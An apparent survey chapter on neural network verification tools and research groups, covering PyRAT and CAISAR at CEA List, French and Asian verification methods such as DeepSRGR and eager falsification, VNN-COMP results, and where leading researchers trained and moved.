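PyRAT scores each input by multiplying the width of its range by its influence on the output, which PyRAT reads from the zonotope, and splits the input with the highest score. In the example network, the zonotope for y contains x1 but not x2, so x1 scores 2 and x2 scores 0. PyRAT therefore splits x1, and two such splits prove the property, as in the Oxford group's search. CEA List developed this rule, called ReCIPH, with Caterina Urban of Inria.

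PyRAT scores a neuron for splitting by multiplying its influence on the output by the estimated effect of fixing it as active or inactive. Like BaBSR's score, this leaves out the split's effect on other neurons.

The number of inputs mainly determines which kind of split works better. Lemesle and colleagues compared the two kinds using constrained zonotopes and a single processor thread, with a GPU for the image network.

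| Problems | Inputs | Settled by splitting inputs | Settled by splitting neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mooring-line failures | 7 | 4 of 4 in 140 s | 4 of 4 in 95 s |
| LinearizeNN controllers | 4 | 60 of 60 in 192 s | 19 of 60 in 2,521 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 185 of 186 in 2,921 s | 125 of 186 in 11,022 s |
| CIFAR-100 photos | 3,072 | 20 of 100 in 8,216 s | 44 of 100 in 6,277 s |

On CIFAR-100, splitting inputs let PyRAT settle no additional cases compared with using no splits, which fits the Oxford group's reason for splitting neurons on images. The competition version of PyRAT splits inputs on small problems and neurons on larger ReLU networks.

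The hybrid zonotope method proved all four mooring-line properties in about six seconds, but it settled only 36 of the ACAS Xu properties and timed out on every CIFAR-100 problem.

### Rounding on a CPU

In its sound mode, PyRAT rounds every result both down and up, much as ETH Zurich's GPUPoly does. This prevents PyRAT's own rounding errors from invalidating a proof, but those of the deployed network may still do so.

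Unlike GPUPoly, PyRAT can run its sound mode only on CPUs, because it uses PyTorch for GPU calculations and cannot control the direction of rounding there. Users can turn the sound mode off to save time.

Kaulen and colleagues report that PyRAT ran on a machine without a GPU in VNN-COMP 2025. In 2026 it used a GPU machine, so any proofs it computed on the GPU lack this protection. The organisers still recorded no wrong answers from PyRAT in the main part of the 2026 competition. Lemesle and colleagues report that it was one of only two verifiers judged correct on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples.

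### Properties of more than one network

An engineer who compresses a network may want to prove that the compressed network gives nearly the same answers as the original. The first version of VNN-LIB could not express this, because a property could refer to only one network. VNN-LIB 2.0, released in 2026, lets a property refer to several.

Zonotopes suit such properties because two networks can share the same varying numbers for their inputs. Suppose an engineer compares the example network with an identical copy. The difference between their outputs is always 0, but a tool that bounds each output separately gets −1 to 3 for both, and −4 to 4 for the difference. With shared inputs, the two outputs are:

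- y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4
- y′ = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e5 + 0.5·e6

Subtracting one from the other cancels e1, which narrows the range to −2 to 2. The rest of the error comes from relaxing each network's ReLUs separately.

Ladner and colleagues report that PyRAT's team used the tool's zonotopes in 2026 to handle properties with several inputs or networks. Two new ACAS Xu benchmarks were available only in a new format. PyRAT settled 40 of the 50 problems in the "isomorphic" benchmark and all 50 in the "monotonic" one.

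### CAISAR, a front end for several verifiers

CEA List had already developed CAISAR, an open-source platform for expressing such properties and sending each one to several verifiers. *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025) describes a version that supports nine tools, including PyRAT, Marabou, nnenum and alpha-beta-CROWN. CAISAR builds on Why3, an established platform for proving programs correct, and uses Why3's language, WhyML.

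CAISAR moves parts of the property into the network. For ACAS Xu, one property says that the score for "clear of conflict" is at most 1,500. But the network works with rescaled numbers, and on its scale the limit is about 3.99. Usually someone converts the limits beforehand, and the verifier never sees the original property. With CAISAR, the process goes as follows:

1. The user writes the property in the original units and includes the formulas for rescaling.
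2. CAISAR loads the network and fills in all the fixed values.
3. It turns the rescaling formulas into extra operations at the start and end of the network.
4. It gives the enlarged network and the remaining simple limits to each verifier, then collects the answers.

The same method can join two networks into one, or make a network that outputs the difference between them.

The extra operations can cause problems for the verifiers. Alberti and colleagues tested ten ACAS Xu properties, each on one network, first with the usual converted limits and then with the rescaling inside the network.

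| Verifier | Settled with converted limits | Settled with rescaling inside | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| nnenum | 10 | 7 | Crashed on three enlarged networks |
| PyRAT | 6 | 2 | Timed out on the rest |
| Marabou | 7 | 0 | Did not support an operation CAISAR needs |
| Marabou's Python version | 7 | 0 | Reported five counterexamples to properties that other tools proved |

PyRAT's six out of ten is surprisingly low, since it settled nearly all the ACAS Xu properties in its developers' tests. Different settings may explain the gap. The false counterexamples are a good reason to run several verifiers on the same property. The CAISAR team reported the problem to Marabou's developers.

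CAISAR can express some properties that the verifiers cannot prove. One test property required two networks in sequence to keep giving the right label. Marabou's Python version could not prove it, and PyRAT and nnenum timed out after an hour. Every verifier timed out on another property, which required the outputs of two networks to differ by at most 0.125.

CAISAR also translates support vector machines, an older kind of classifier, into a form that network verifiers can read. On ten images of digits, PyRAT gave the same answers as SAVer, a specialised tool, but took about 20 seconds per image, while SAVer took less than a tenth of a second.

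Cordeiro and colleagues, who include CEA researchers, compare CAISAR with Vehicle, a language that uses Marabou by default. CAISAR connects to far more verifiers and lets them work together. Vehicle can check that lists of numbers have the right length before verification starts.

### Fairness and other domains around Paris

Urban's group, at Inria and the École normale supérieure, built Libra to verify the fairness of neural networks. Libra checks whether changing a sensitive attribute, such as a person's age or sex, can change a network's decision. It divides the input space into regions, groups them by the activation patterns they allow, and works backwards from each decision to find inputs for which the attribute affects the outcome.

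Suppose the example network approves a loan when y is above 1, and x2 is the sensitive attribute. The network always approves the loan if x1 is above 0.5 and always refuses it if x1 is 0 or less, so x2 can change the decision only when x1 is between these values. The network is therefore provably fair for three quarters of the range of x1. This partial result is more informative than a single counterexample because it shows how much of the input space is affected. Vanderbilt's fairness tests instead counted individual people from a data set.

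Éric Goubault and Sylvie Putot, at the École polytechnique, helped bring zonotopes into program analysis long before PyRAT, partly to study rounding errors. In 2021 they and their colleagues applied tropical polyhedra to neural networks. These shapes are defined by inequalities made of maximums and sums, so they can represent ReLU's max(0, z) exactly but have to approximate the weighted sums between layers, while zonotopes do the reverse.

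### Toulouse and aircraft

Several groups work in Toulouse, where Airbus assembles many of its aircraft. They include the aerospace research agency ONERA, the engineering school ISAE-SUPAERO, the technology institute IRT Saint Exupéry, and ANITI, an institute where universities and companies work together on AI. Airbus publishes decomon, an open-source library that computes linear bounds for networks built with the Keras library, much as auto_LiRPA does for PyTorch.

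Toulouse researchers also train networks with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the output cannot change by more than the input does. If positive scores mean "yes" and negative scores mean "no", a score of 0.3 guarantees the same answer for every input within a distance of 0.3. Unlike DeepGO, this method does not rely on an estimated constant. The limit has to be imposed during training, because dividing an ordinary network's output by its Lipschitz constant would shrink the scores by the same factor and leave the guaranteed distance unchanged.

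Researchers from Airbus and ANITI have studied networks that find the runway in images taken from a landing aircraft. One useful property to verify is that the box the network draws around the runway overlaps sufficiently with the correct box. The researchers extended interval bounds to cover this overlap.

A study of ACAS Xu came closer to a complete system. The original lookup table gives the correct advice for every situation, so engineers don't have to invent separate properties for the networks. They check that, within each small region of inputs, the networks can give only advice that the table also gives there. Researchers working on aircraft certification proposed this approach in 2021, and Airbus later applied it with PyRAT.

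PyRAT analysed the networks after they had been compressed to use 8-bit integers. Most of their calculations use whole numbers, which reduces floating-point error, and PyRAT accounted for the error that remained. Lemesle and colleagues report that Airbus could then design a hybrid system that uses the networks only where PyRAT has verified them. Airbus also presented a way to certify this system under ED-324/ARP6983, an aviation standard for machine learning. Lemesle and colleagues do not report how much of the input space PyRAT verified, so it is hard to judge how often the system could use the networks.

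### What companies asked for

The Airbus study led CEA List to add support for rounding to integers. Rounding to the nearest integer changes a number by at most 0.5, so PyRAT represents the rounded value as the original value plus 0.5 times a new variable.

Another partner, the energy company Technip Energies, wanted to check a network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. The network has only 75 hidden neurons, but the properties cover such large input ranges that at least 60% of the neurons are unstable. PyRAT proved all four properties by splitting. One of them took 10,113 analyses with ordinary zonotopes, but only 1,067 with constrained zonotopes and neuron splits.

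In Confiance.ai, a French research programme with industrial partners, images of 224 by 224 pixels counted as small, so CEA List added GPU support to PyRAT and reduced its memory use. CEA List also helped train image classifiers to be easier to verify. The classifiers reached 95% accuracy, and PyRAT proved them robust to small changes in more than 90% of the test images.

These are real industrial problems, but the accounts come from PyRAT's developers, and none describes a verified network in service. Alberti and colleagues also mention industrial uses of CAISAR, but these are not public, so outsiders cannot assess them. There is even less evidence for defence. The European Defence Fund has partly funded PyRAT through a project called AINCEPTION, but Lemesle and colleagues describe no military application. Better support for the chips inside small devices is still only planned.

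### A closed-source verifier

PyRAT is the only tool in VNN-COMP 2026 that Ladner and colleagues list with a closed-source licence, although academics can use it free for research. CEA List probably benefits from being able to sell licences to companies, which could help pay for long-term maintenance. Alberti and colleagues note that SAVer, whose developers published its models and data, no longer seems to be under active development. Astrée, which the German company AbsInt now sells, is a successful precedent for commercial licensing.

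Because PyRAT's source code is closed, outsiders cannot check it for mistakes that might undermine a result that a property holds. They also cannot repair or adapt the tool if CEA List stops maintaining it. Open verifiers have part of the same problem, since several rely on Gurobi or MATLAB, which are also closed.

The licence may matter little to an aircraft manufacturer, which could negotiate access to the code. It is a bigger obstacle for other researchers. Certificates like Marabou's would help these researchers, but Lemesle and colleagues do not describe an option to produce them.

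## Research groups in China and Singapore

The main groups in China and Singapore have mostly published methods that make other people's verifiers faster or more precise, or that estimate how often a property fails, whereas CEA List built its own verifier.

Most of these researchers came from formal methods. Lijun Zhang, at the Institute of Software of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing, worked on model checking for systems that behave partly at random, as did Kwiatkowska's group at Oxford. Jun Sun, at Singapore Management University, had helped build PAT, a model checker for concurrent systems, and also works on software testing. Fu Song, who was at ShanghaiTech University when he did the work described here, combines model checking with computer security. Min Zhang's group belongs to a laboratory for trustworthy computing at East China Normal University in Shanghai. The groups often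 write papers together.

### DeepSRGR

ETH Zurich's DeepPoly can only return "unknown" when its bounds are too loose to prove a property. Yang, Li and colleagues presented DeepSRGR, a tool that uses the failed attempt to improve the bounds, in *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* (2020). DeepSRGR takes DeepPoly's relaxation and adds the condition that the property is false. If the property is true, the remaining region is "spurious", meaning that it contains no behaviour of the real network. DeepSRGR tries to prove that the region is spurious by shrinking it.

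On the example network, this leads to the same proof as Planet's, with an upper bound of 2.4. Yang and colleagues use a different network, with two inputs between −1 and 1:

- y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)
- y2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 + 2.5)

The property is that y2 is always greater than y1. It is true, since the difference never falls below 0.5. The proof goes as follows:

1. The second neuron is always active. The first is unstable, with an input between −2 and 2. DeepPoly gives y2 − y1 ≥ 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 1.5, which can be as low as −0.5, so the proof fails.
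2. Wherever the property is false, that expression must be 0 or less, so x1 + 3·x2 is at most −3.
3. Linear programming then limits x1 to between −1 and 0, x2 to between −1 and −2/3, and the first neuron's input to between −1/3 and 1.
4. With these limits, DeepPoly gives y2 − y1 ≥ 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 + 2.25, which is at least 0.25. This contradicts the assumption that the property is false.

For a classifier, DeepSRGR repeats steps 2 to 4 for each rival class that DeepPoly could not rule out, usually for at most five rounds. It is incomplete because it never splits the problem into cases.

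Smaller ranges don't always give DeepPoly a tighter relaxation, because its lower line has a slope of either 0 or 1. If a neuron's input ranges from −2 to 3, the slope is 1, and an input of 1 must give an output of at least 1. If the range shrinks to between −2 and 1, the slope becomes 0, and the relaxation allows an output of 0 for the same input. The bounds can therefore fluctuate from round to round.

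Yang and colleagues compared the two tools on 50 MNIST images per network, at distances they chose to be very challenging.

| Hidden layers | Proved by DeepPoly | Proved by DeepSRGR | DeepSRGR's average time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 100 neurons | 14 | 35 | 13 minutes | 56 minutes |
| 6 of 100 neurons | 19 | 31 | 28 minutes | 2.1 hours |
| 6 of 200 neurons | 14 | 25 | 1.7 hours | 6.4 hours |
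| 9 of 200 neurons | 25 | 36 | 2.5 hours | 17 hours |

DeepSRGR gains a lot of precision but takes a long time, even on a server that ran up to 96 processes at once. The experiment didn't compare it with a complete verifier, so it doesn't show whether branch and bound would have used that time better. Allowing more rounds helped little. On the smallest of these networks, raising the limit from 5 to 20 rounds verified 2 of the 15 remaining images, and raising it to 50 verified no others. DeepSRGR also ignores rounding errors, because linear programming that accounts for them was too slow.

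Even when DeepSRGR fails to prove a property, it can still put an upper bound on the share of inputs that break it. In the small example, the limits from step 3 enclose an area of 1/3 and the input square has an area of 4, so if DeepSRGR had stopped there, it would have proved that at most 1/12 of the inputs break the property. Yang and colleagues tested this on ACAS Xu networks, comparing DeepSRGR with DeepPoly run on 32 pieces of the input region. In more than three quarters of the cases, DeepSRGR's upper bound was less than a tenth of DeepPoly's.

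### Counting failures exactly

A program can sometimes count the bad inputs to a binarised network exactly. The weights and neuron outputs in these networks are all −1 or 1, which suits small devices. In 2021 Yedi Zhang, Song and colleagues presented BDD4BNN, which analyses binarised networks with binary decision diagrams. These are flowcharts that test one variable at a time and merge branches that continue in the same way.

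Take a neuron that outputs 1 if x1 + x2 − x3 is at least 0, and −1 otherwise, where each input is −1 or 1. The sum is at least 0 exactly when at least two of the inputs match their weights, meaning that x1 is 1, x2 is 1 or x3 is −1. The diagram only has to keep track of the number of matches:

| Test | Matches so far | If it matches | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 = 1 | 0 | Test x2, with one match | Test x2, with none |
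| x2 = 1 | 1 | Output 1 | Test x3 |
| x2 = 1 | 0 | Test x3 | Output −1 |
| x3 = −1 | 1 | Output 1 | Output −1 |

This takes four tests, while a full tree would have seven. For a neuron with 100 inputs, the diagram needs at most 5,050 tests and the tree about 10^30.

The inputs that change the output are then easy to count. The input (1, 1, −1) has three matches, so the neuron outputs 1. Flipping one value leaves two matches and doesn't change the output, but flipping two does. The neuron is therefore robust to one flip, but fails on three of the seven inputs within two flips, counting the original. To analyse a whole network, the tool has to combine the diagrams of many neurons, and the result can become too large to store.

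Researchers at the National University of Singapore worked on the same counting problem in 2019. Their tool, NPAQ, translates a binarised network into a logical formula and estimates how many solutions the formula has. The estimate is guaranteed, with high probability, to be within a set error limit.

Quantised networks are less extreme, and typically store numbers as 8-bit integers. Suppose a neuron computes 0.3·x1 + 0.5·x2 and rounds the result to a whole number q. Integer programming can express the rounding with two constraints and the requirement that q is a whole number:

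q − 0.5 ≤ 0.3·x1 + 0.5·x2 ≤ q + 0.5

Song's group used the integer programming approach in its 2022 tool, QVIP. If x1 is 3 and x2 is 4, the sum is 2.9, and this approach allows q to be only 3, while PyRAT's relaxation would allow anything from 2.4 to 3.4. (A sum of exactly 2.5 would need an extra rule.) The integer programming approach is more precise, but every rounded neuron adds a whole-number variable for the solver to search over.

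### Eager falsification

In *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Guo, Wan and colleagues start with the class that seems most likely to outscore the correct one. To prove that a digit classifier is robust on an image of a 7, for example, a verifier has to show that none of the other nine digits can get a higher score. If one of them can, the verifier can stop as soon as it finds a counterexample, so checking the likeliest digit first can save time.

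The researchers use symbolic intervals, like those in ReluVal, to bound each class's score. They define a rival class's "affinity" as its upper bound minus the correct class's lower bound. In their example, class 3 is correct and its score lies between 1 and 14, so a rival's affinity is its upper bound minus 1.

| Rival | Score | Affinity | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | 4 to 24 | 24 − 1 = 23 | First |
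| Class 4 | −4 to 8 | 8 − 1 = 7 | Second |
| Class 2 | −11 to 0 | None | Discarded |

Class 2 can never win, because its highest possible score is below the correct class's lowest. The order of the rival classes depends on how much the image may change. For one image of a 7, the classifier's second choice was the digit 3. When each pixel could change by up to 3 brightness steps, the bounds excluded every rival, which proved the image robust. At 5 steps, the most suspicious rival was also the digit 3, but at 7 steps it was the digit 9.

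Guo and colleagues added this procedure to MIPVerify, Neurify, DeepZ and DeepPoly. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) applied an earlier version to the first three. The table shows total times for 100 MNIST images, including sorting time. The top two rows come from the later paper and the rest from the earlier one.

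| Verifier | ReLUs | Largest change | Original time | Time with sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | 5,704 | 5 | 2,362 s | 11 s |
| DeepZ | 48,064 | 35 | 2,902 s | 397 s |
| MIPVerify | 48 | 1 | 84 s | 2 s |
| MIPVerify | 48 | 11 | 1,218 s | 1,211 s |
| Neurify | 200 | 9 | 141 s | 172 s |

The paper's headline speedup of 218 times comes from the top row, but that speedup has little to do with falsification. All 100 images were robust, so there were no counterexamples to find early. The bounds computed for sorting had already ruled out almost every rival, so DeepZ had only a fraction of a second of work left.

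Neurify is a better test of the ordering itself, because it already discards impossible rivals. Guo and colleagues report a speedup of up to 4.55 times for Neurify. This is close to the fivefold speedup one would expect if one rival out of nine has a counterexample and every check takes equally long, because a random order then needs five checks on average and a perfect order needs one. In the earlier tests, sorting often made Neurify slower at larger distances, but it sometimes helped Neurify prove more images before reaching its limit on refinements. On the smallest network, at a distance of 7, the number of images proved rose from 44 to 49.

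Related work from Shanghai also looks for counterexamples early. *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses attacks to guide verification. In *CLEVEREST* (2022), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues add adversarial attacks to a method that verifies a simplified network and makes it more detailed whenever a counterexample turns out to be false. They use the attacks to reduce the number of formal checks, and report significant savings on ACAS Xu.

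### SOCRATES

By 2020, researchers comparing verifiers had to convert every network and property into each tool's format. To address this, Pham, Li and Sun (2020) at Singapore Management University built *SOCRATES*, an open-source platform that reads a network, a property and a choice of analysis method from one file. The methods include DeepPoly and DeepSRGR, which Sun had helped develop.

The property language can refer to two inputs at once, as fairness properties require. VNN-LIB gained this ability only with version 2.0.

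SOCRATES also has two methods of its own. One searches for counterexamples by turning the negated property into a number that measures how far an input is from breaking the property. It adds the numbers for conditions joined by "and", and multiplies them for conditions joined by "or", so the total is 0 only when the input is a counterexample. For the property "y is at most 1.5" on the example network, the input (0.5, 0) gives y = 1 and a distance of about 0.5. Following the gradient increases x1 until it passes 0.75, where the distance reaches 0.

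The other method, statistical model checking, tests random inputs until it has enough evidence that the property holds with at least a chosen probability. It keeps a ratio that starts at 1, falls slightly with each success and rises with each failure. With a target of 95%, a margin of half a percentage point either way and error rates of 5%, each success multiplies the ratio by 0.945/0.955, and each failure by 0.055/0.045. The test accepts the property when the ratio falls to about 0.053. With no failures, that takes 280 samples, and each failure adds about 20 more.

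A property can pass the statistical test and still be false. On one ACAS Xu network, property 2 passed after 300 samples, in less than a second. The counterexample search then refuted it, also in less than a second.

Pham and colleagues ran both methods on 2,494 tasks and found counterexamples for about 1,000 of them in under two hours. They don't compare these results with another tool's, but some can be compared with those in the Reluplex study. The search in SOCRATES refuted property 2 on 28 of 36 networks in 23 seconds, while Reluplex refuted it on 35 in 23 hours on a different computer. The search also missed the counterexample to property 8 that Reluplex had found. The statistical test accepted property 2 on all 36 networks when the target was 95%, and on 14 when it was 99%.

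### ACT and other routes into tools

Other groups' software now includes some of this work. Min Zhang co-authored the paper that introduced Marabou's proof certificates. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) cites eager falsification and applies the idea of ordering to the cases in a branch-and-bound search, which can number in the thousands, rather than to nine rival classes.

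Guanqin Zhang and Yulei Sui at the University of New South Wales built ACT (Abstract Constraint Transformation), an open-source verifier whose search draws partly on eager falsification. Zhang had already written about falsification in *Eager to Stop*, which warns that verifiers based on relaxations may produce more misleading counterexamples than real ones.

According to Ladner and colleagues, ACT's front end translates networks and properties into a common internal form. Its back end then computes bounds and splits the problem, processing many cases at once on a CPU or GPU. One component generates constraints and another solves them. ACT can also mutate inputs and test them in parallel, much as software testers do with ordinary programs.

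ACT also checks verifiers for bugs by running the network on sample inputs and comparing the outputs with the computed bounds. If a verifier computed an upper bound of 1.8 for y in the example network, the input (1, 0) would expose the mistake by producing y = 2. This check can reveal an unsound bound but can't prove that a bound is sound. ACT entered 14 of the 30 benchmarks in 2026.

### Absence from VNN-COMP

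Brix and colleagues list eight entrants for 2024 and thirteen for 2026, and none is a tool from a Chinese or Singaporean institution. The papers give no reason for this, so readers can only infer one from the methods and the rules.

The most likely reason is that much of this work is not a separate tool. Guo and colleagues write that eager falsification can be added to other approaches and does not compete with them. The competition ranks whole verifiers, so a version of Neurify made faster by eager falsification would still have been mostly Columbia's work.

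DeepSRGR is slow. It averaged 13 minutes on its smallest network in the table, while the rules limit each benchmark to six hours in total, or 3.6 minutes per problem for a benchmark of 100 problems.

The scoring also gives no credit for much of what these groups compute. For example, a proof that at most 1% of inputs fail scores no points when the question is whether any input fails. Statistical answers are riskier because wrong ones lose points. With a 95% target, the statistical test in SOCRATES would have given 35 wrong answers on property 2.

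Academic incentives may also contribute, since researchers can publish a new method without maintaining software for years. But those incentives exist everywhere, and groups in Europe and the United States have kept entering, so they can't be the whole explanation.

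## Where the researchers trained and where they went

VNN-COMP reports list each team's members, so they show who kept building verifiers. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* names 40 people on twelve teams, and Ladner and colleagues name 34 people for 2026. Only Huan Zhang, Taylor Johnson, Stanley Bak and David Shriver appear in both years. The first three lead university groups. Shriver, who was at the University of Virginia in 2021, entered alone in 2026 with no affiliation.

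Bak and Johnson stayed with their tools while their teammates changed, which is roughly what one would expect as students graduate. Bak entered nnenum by himself in 2021, with Ali Arjomandbigdeli in 2024 and 2025, and with Doug Wehbe and Eli Pregerson in 2026. Johnson's only teammate on NNV in 2021 was Neelanjana Pal. By 2026 he had three teammates, and Pal was not among them.

The other 36 people may not have left the field. Haoze Wu, who was on the Marabou team in 2021, helped organise the 2026 competition without entering a tool. In 2025 he and Guy Katz published a paper with Tobias Ladner of the CORA team on proof production. The team lists don't include this kind of work or any verification people do inside companies.

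### Sixteen careers

The table gives the latest position that a source confirms for each person, which isn't always the one they held in 2026. The year is the source's date, except for Müller, whose current post appears only in undated sources.

| Person | Tools or methods | Adviser or early group | Latest confirmed position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guy Katz | Reluplex, Marabou | Reluplex team, Stanford | Hebrew University of Jerusalem, 2024 |
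| Haoze Wu | Marabou | Marabou team, Stanford | Amherst College and VMware Research, 2026 |
| Gagandeep Singh | DeepPoly, ERAN | Püschel and Vechev, ETH Zurich | University of Illinois (UIUC), 2026 |
| Mark Müller | PRIMA, MN-BaB | Vechev, ETH Zurich | LogicStar AI, undated |
| Huan Zhang | CROWN and its successors | Hsieh, UC Davis and UCLA | UIUC, 2026 |
| Shiqi Wang | ReluVal, beta-CROWN | Jana, Columbia | Columbia, 2021 |
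| Kaidi Xu | auto_LiRPA, alpha-CROWN | Northeastern | Drexel, 2024 |
| Eric Wong | Convex certificates | Kolter, Carnegie Mellon | Carnegie Mellon, 2017 |
| Rudy Bunel | Branch and bound | Kumar, Oxford | Oxford, 2017 |
| Alessandro De Palma | OVAL-BaB | Kumar, Oxford | Oxford, 2021 |
| Hoang-Dung Tran | NNV, StarV | Johnson, Vanderbilt | University of Nebraska-Lincoln, 2023 |
| Stanley Bak | nnenum, vibecheck | Star-set work with Vanderbilt | Stony Brook, 2026 |
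| Xiaowei Huang | DLV, DeepGO | Kwiatkowska, Oxford | Liverpool, 2018 |
| Min Wu | DLV, DeepGame | Kwiatkowska, Oxford | Oxford, 2018 |
| Elena Botoeva | Venus, NeVer2, Bright | Lomuscio, Imperial | University of Kent, 2026 |
| Patrick Henriksen | VeriNet | Lomuscio, Imperial | Imperial, 2021 |

The table lists Wang, Wong, Bunel, De Palma, Min Wu and Henriksen only at the places where they did their early work. Most of them have probably moved since, so the table can't show what share of these researchers stayed in universities.

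The OVAL group had no verifier in the 2026 competition, but three of its members helped to create a training method used for one of the harder benchmarks. De Palma, Bunel and Kumar published the method, MTL-IBP, in 2024 with Lomuscio and two researchers who had worked on DeepMind's certificates. Konstantin Kaulen used it to train the six networks in the "challenging certified training" benchmark.

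### Singh takes abstract interpretation to Illinois

Gagandeep Singh finished his doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2020. Martin Vechev and Markus Püschel co-advised him, according to Seidlitz in *Breakthroughs in Automated Formal Reasoning Lead to Gagandeep Singh's Prestigious Dissertation Award*. His dissertation won the John C. Reynolds Doctoral Dissertation Award, which is for research on programming languages and reflects the group's roots in program analysis.

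Gagandeep Singh moved to UIUC but stayed on the ERAN team for the 2021 competition, alongside Müller, Püschel and Vechev in Zurich. In 2022 he published work with Vechev and others on sharing parts of a proof between verification problems. At UIUC he also began research on incremental verifiers, which reuse earlier work when a network changes. His website lists a paper on transferring proofs under February 2022, a US National Science Foundation award for incremental verifiers under February 2023 and a paper on incremental verification under April 2023.

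Gagandeep Singh's group then treated the design of verifiers as a programming-language problem. At ETH, researchers had worked out each new abstract domain by hand and programmed it separately. In 2024 the group released ConstraintFlow, a small language for describing such analyses. Avaljot Singh, a doctoral student whom Gagandeep Singh advises with Charith Mendis, is one of the people building it. The approach from Zurich has therefore reached another generation of students, though they are not building a new version of ERAN.

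Gagandeep Singh has also kept teaching the older subject, formal methods. The Siebel School's *Gagandeep Singh* page lists a course on formal methods for software every spring from 2023 to 2026 and one on trustworthy AI every autumn from 2022 to 2025.

Huan Zhang, a lead developer of CROWN, later joined Illinois, where Singh, a lead developer of DeepPoly, also works. The two methods are nearly equivalent, but the two lines of work have not merged into one tool. Singh was not on Zhang's competition team in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

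### Tran and the spread of star sets

Hoang-Dung Tran was first author of the 2019 paper, written in Johnson's group at Vanderbilt, that introduced star sets to the verification of neural networks. In 2020 he, Bak, Johnson and Kerianne Hobbs published a faster way to enumerate the pieces that ReLUs split a star set into. Bak used this work in nnenum, while NNV remained a Vanderbilt project.

Tran was at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln by 2023, but he was still on the NNV team that year. He and his own colleagues later presented StarV, which also uses star sets but calculates how likely a property is to fail rather than whether it can fail. VNN-COMP awards no points for such a probability, and StarV did not enter in 2024, 2025 or 2026.

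Researchers outside this circle also used star sets. Brix and colleagues describe NeVer2, a 2024 entrant from the universities of Genoa, Sassari and Kent that uses star sets to represent its queries. Its description cites the same star-set paper as those of NNV and nnenum. Armando Tacchella, one of NeVer2's developers, had helped build the original NEVER in 2010. Both tools start with an approximation and refine it, NEVER by narrowing boxes and NeVer2 by splitting unstable neurons.

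### Botoeva, from Venus to Bright

Elena Botoeva was first author of the 2020 paper on Venus, Imperial's MILP-based verifier. Lomuscio's group, now called SAIL, reported in 2020 that Venus and VeriNet were both among the top performers on several benchmarks in the first competition.

By 2024 Botoeva was at the University of Kent and on the NeVer2 team. NeVer2 ran on a CPU, needed no commercial solver, and handled only simple ReLU networks. It used symbolic bounds to find unstable neurons, then split those in early layers or those whose relaxation covered the largest area. It came sixth of eight.

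Two years later she and Max Peeperkorn entered Bright, a verifier they built at Kent. It is written in JAX, a Python library for fast numerical computing, and runs on GPUs. It uses the bound propagation methods of alpha-CROWN and beta-CROWN inside branch and bound. Its developers designed it for research, so users can replace the rule for choosing a split without rewriting the rest of the verifier.

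Bright keeps the MILP approach as an option. Under certain conditions, it can stop splitting a case and pass it to a mixed-integer solver. Venus also divided a problem into cases before calling such a solver, but it relied mainly on the solver, whereas Bright uses bound propagation first.

Bright came seventh in the main part of the 2026 competition, mainly because it entered only 11 of the 24 benchmarks.

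| Tool | Place | Benchmarks entered | Problems solved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta-CROWN | 1 | 24 | 3,164 | 2,344.0 |
| NNV | 5 | 19 | 1,991 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 6 | 13 | 1,776 | 1,055.5 |
| Bright | 7 | 11 | 2,048 | 1,000.5 |

Bright solved more problems than either of the two tools just above it, and the organisers recorded no wrong answers from it. It averaged 91 out of 100 on the benchmarks it entered, compared with 98 for alpha-beta-CROWN across all 24. This is a good result for two people with a tool still under development, but they may have avoided the benchmarks that suited it least. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks so far.

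The field probably influenced Botoeva's change of method more than either university did. Brix and colleagues had already found that the top three teams in 2022 all used GPUs and branch and bound, so anyone starting a verifier after that had a strong reason to do the same.

### Methods that moved without people

Research groups can also adopt each other's methods through published code, without anyone changing jobs. In 2021 Christopher Brix and Thomas Noll of RWTH Aachen entered the competition with Debona, a modified copy of Imperial's VeriNet. Debona allowed the upper and lower bounding lines, which were parallel in VeriNet, to have different slopes. ETH Zurich's group had independently published the same improvement. Kaulen's SuperSimple, also from Aachen, uses auto_LiRPA to compute its bounds. Kaulen deliberately kept it basic so that other tools could be compared with it, and it came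 ninth in 2026.

Vibecheck is a more extreme example. Bak and Wehbe created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. It combines methods from several of the groups in the table: star sets, zonotopes, MILP solving, slopes optimised in the style of alpha-CROWN, and branch and bound on a GPU. It finished second, less than 3% behind alpha-beta-CROWN. Bak had more than five years of experience with verifiers, so a newcomer might not be able to do the same, but the result suggests that an experienced researcher no longer needs to hire someone from another group to use that group's methods.

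### Towards language models

Singh moved into language-model research in late 2023. His announcements from 2021 to mid-2023 are mostly about verification, certified training and program analysis. In November 2023 he reported a grant from a centre run by Amazon and the university to verify the fairness of language models. He announced a method for bypassing the safety training of open language models that December, and a framework for certifying bias in language models' output in May 2024. His website now lists neural network verification as one of 14 research topics.

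He doesn't give a specific reason for the shift, but he presents the newer work as part of the same aim of building systems with formal guarantees about their behaviour. His profile for a 2026 programming-languages conference, also titled *Gagandeep Singh*, mentions certifying and monitoring frontier AI systems. Funding may have helped too, since the Amazon grant came before the first of these papers.

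Others are trying to make verifiers work on language models. Hai Duong and ThanhVu Nguyen, the developers of NeuralSAT, co-wrote the 2026 paper *ZonoGPT* about an abstract domain for large GPT models. They are still working on verification, whereas much of Singh's recent work is on different questions about language models.

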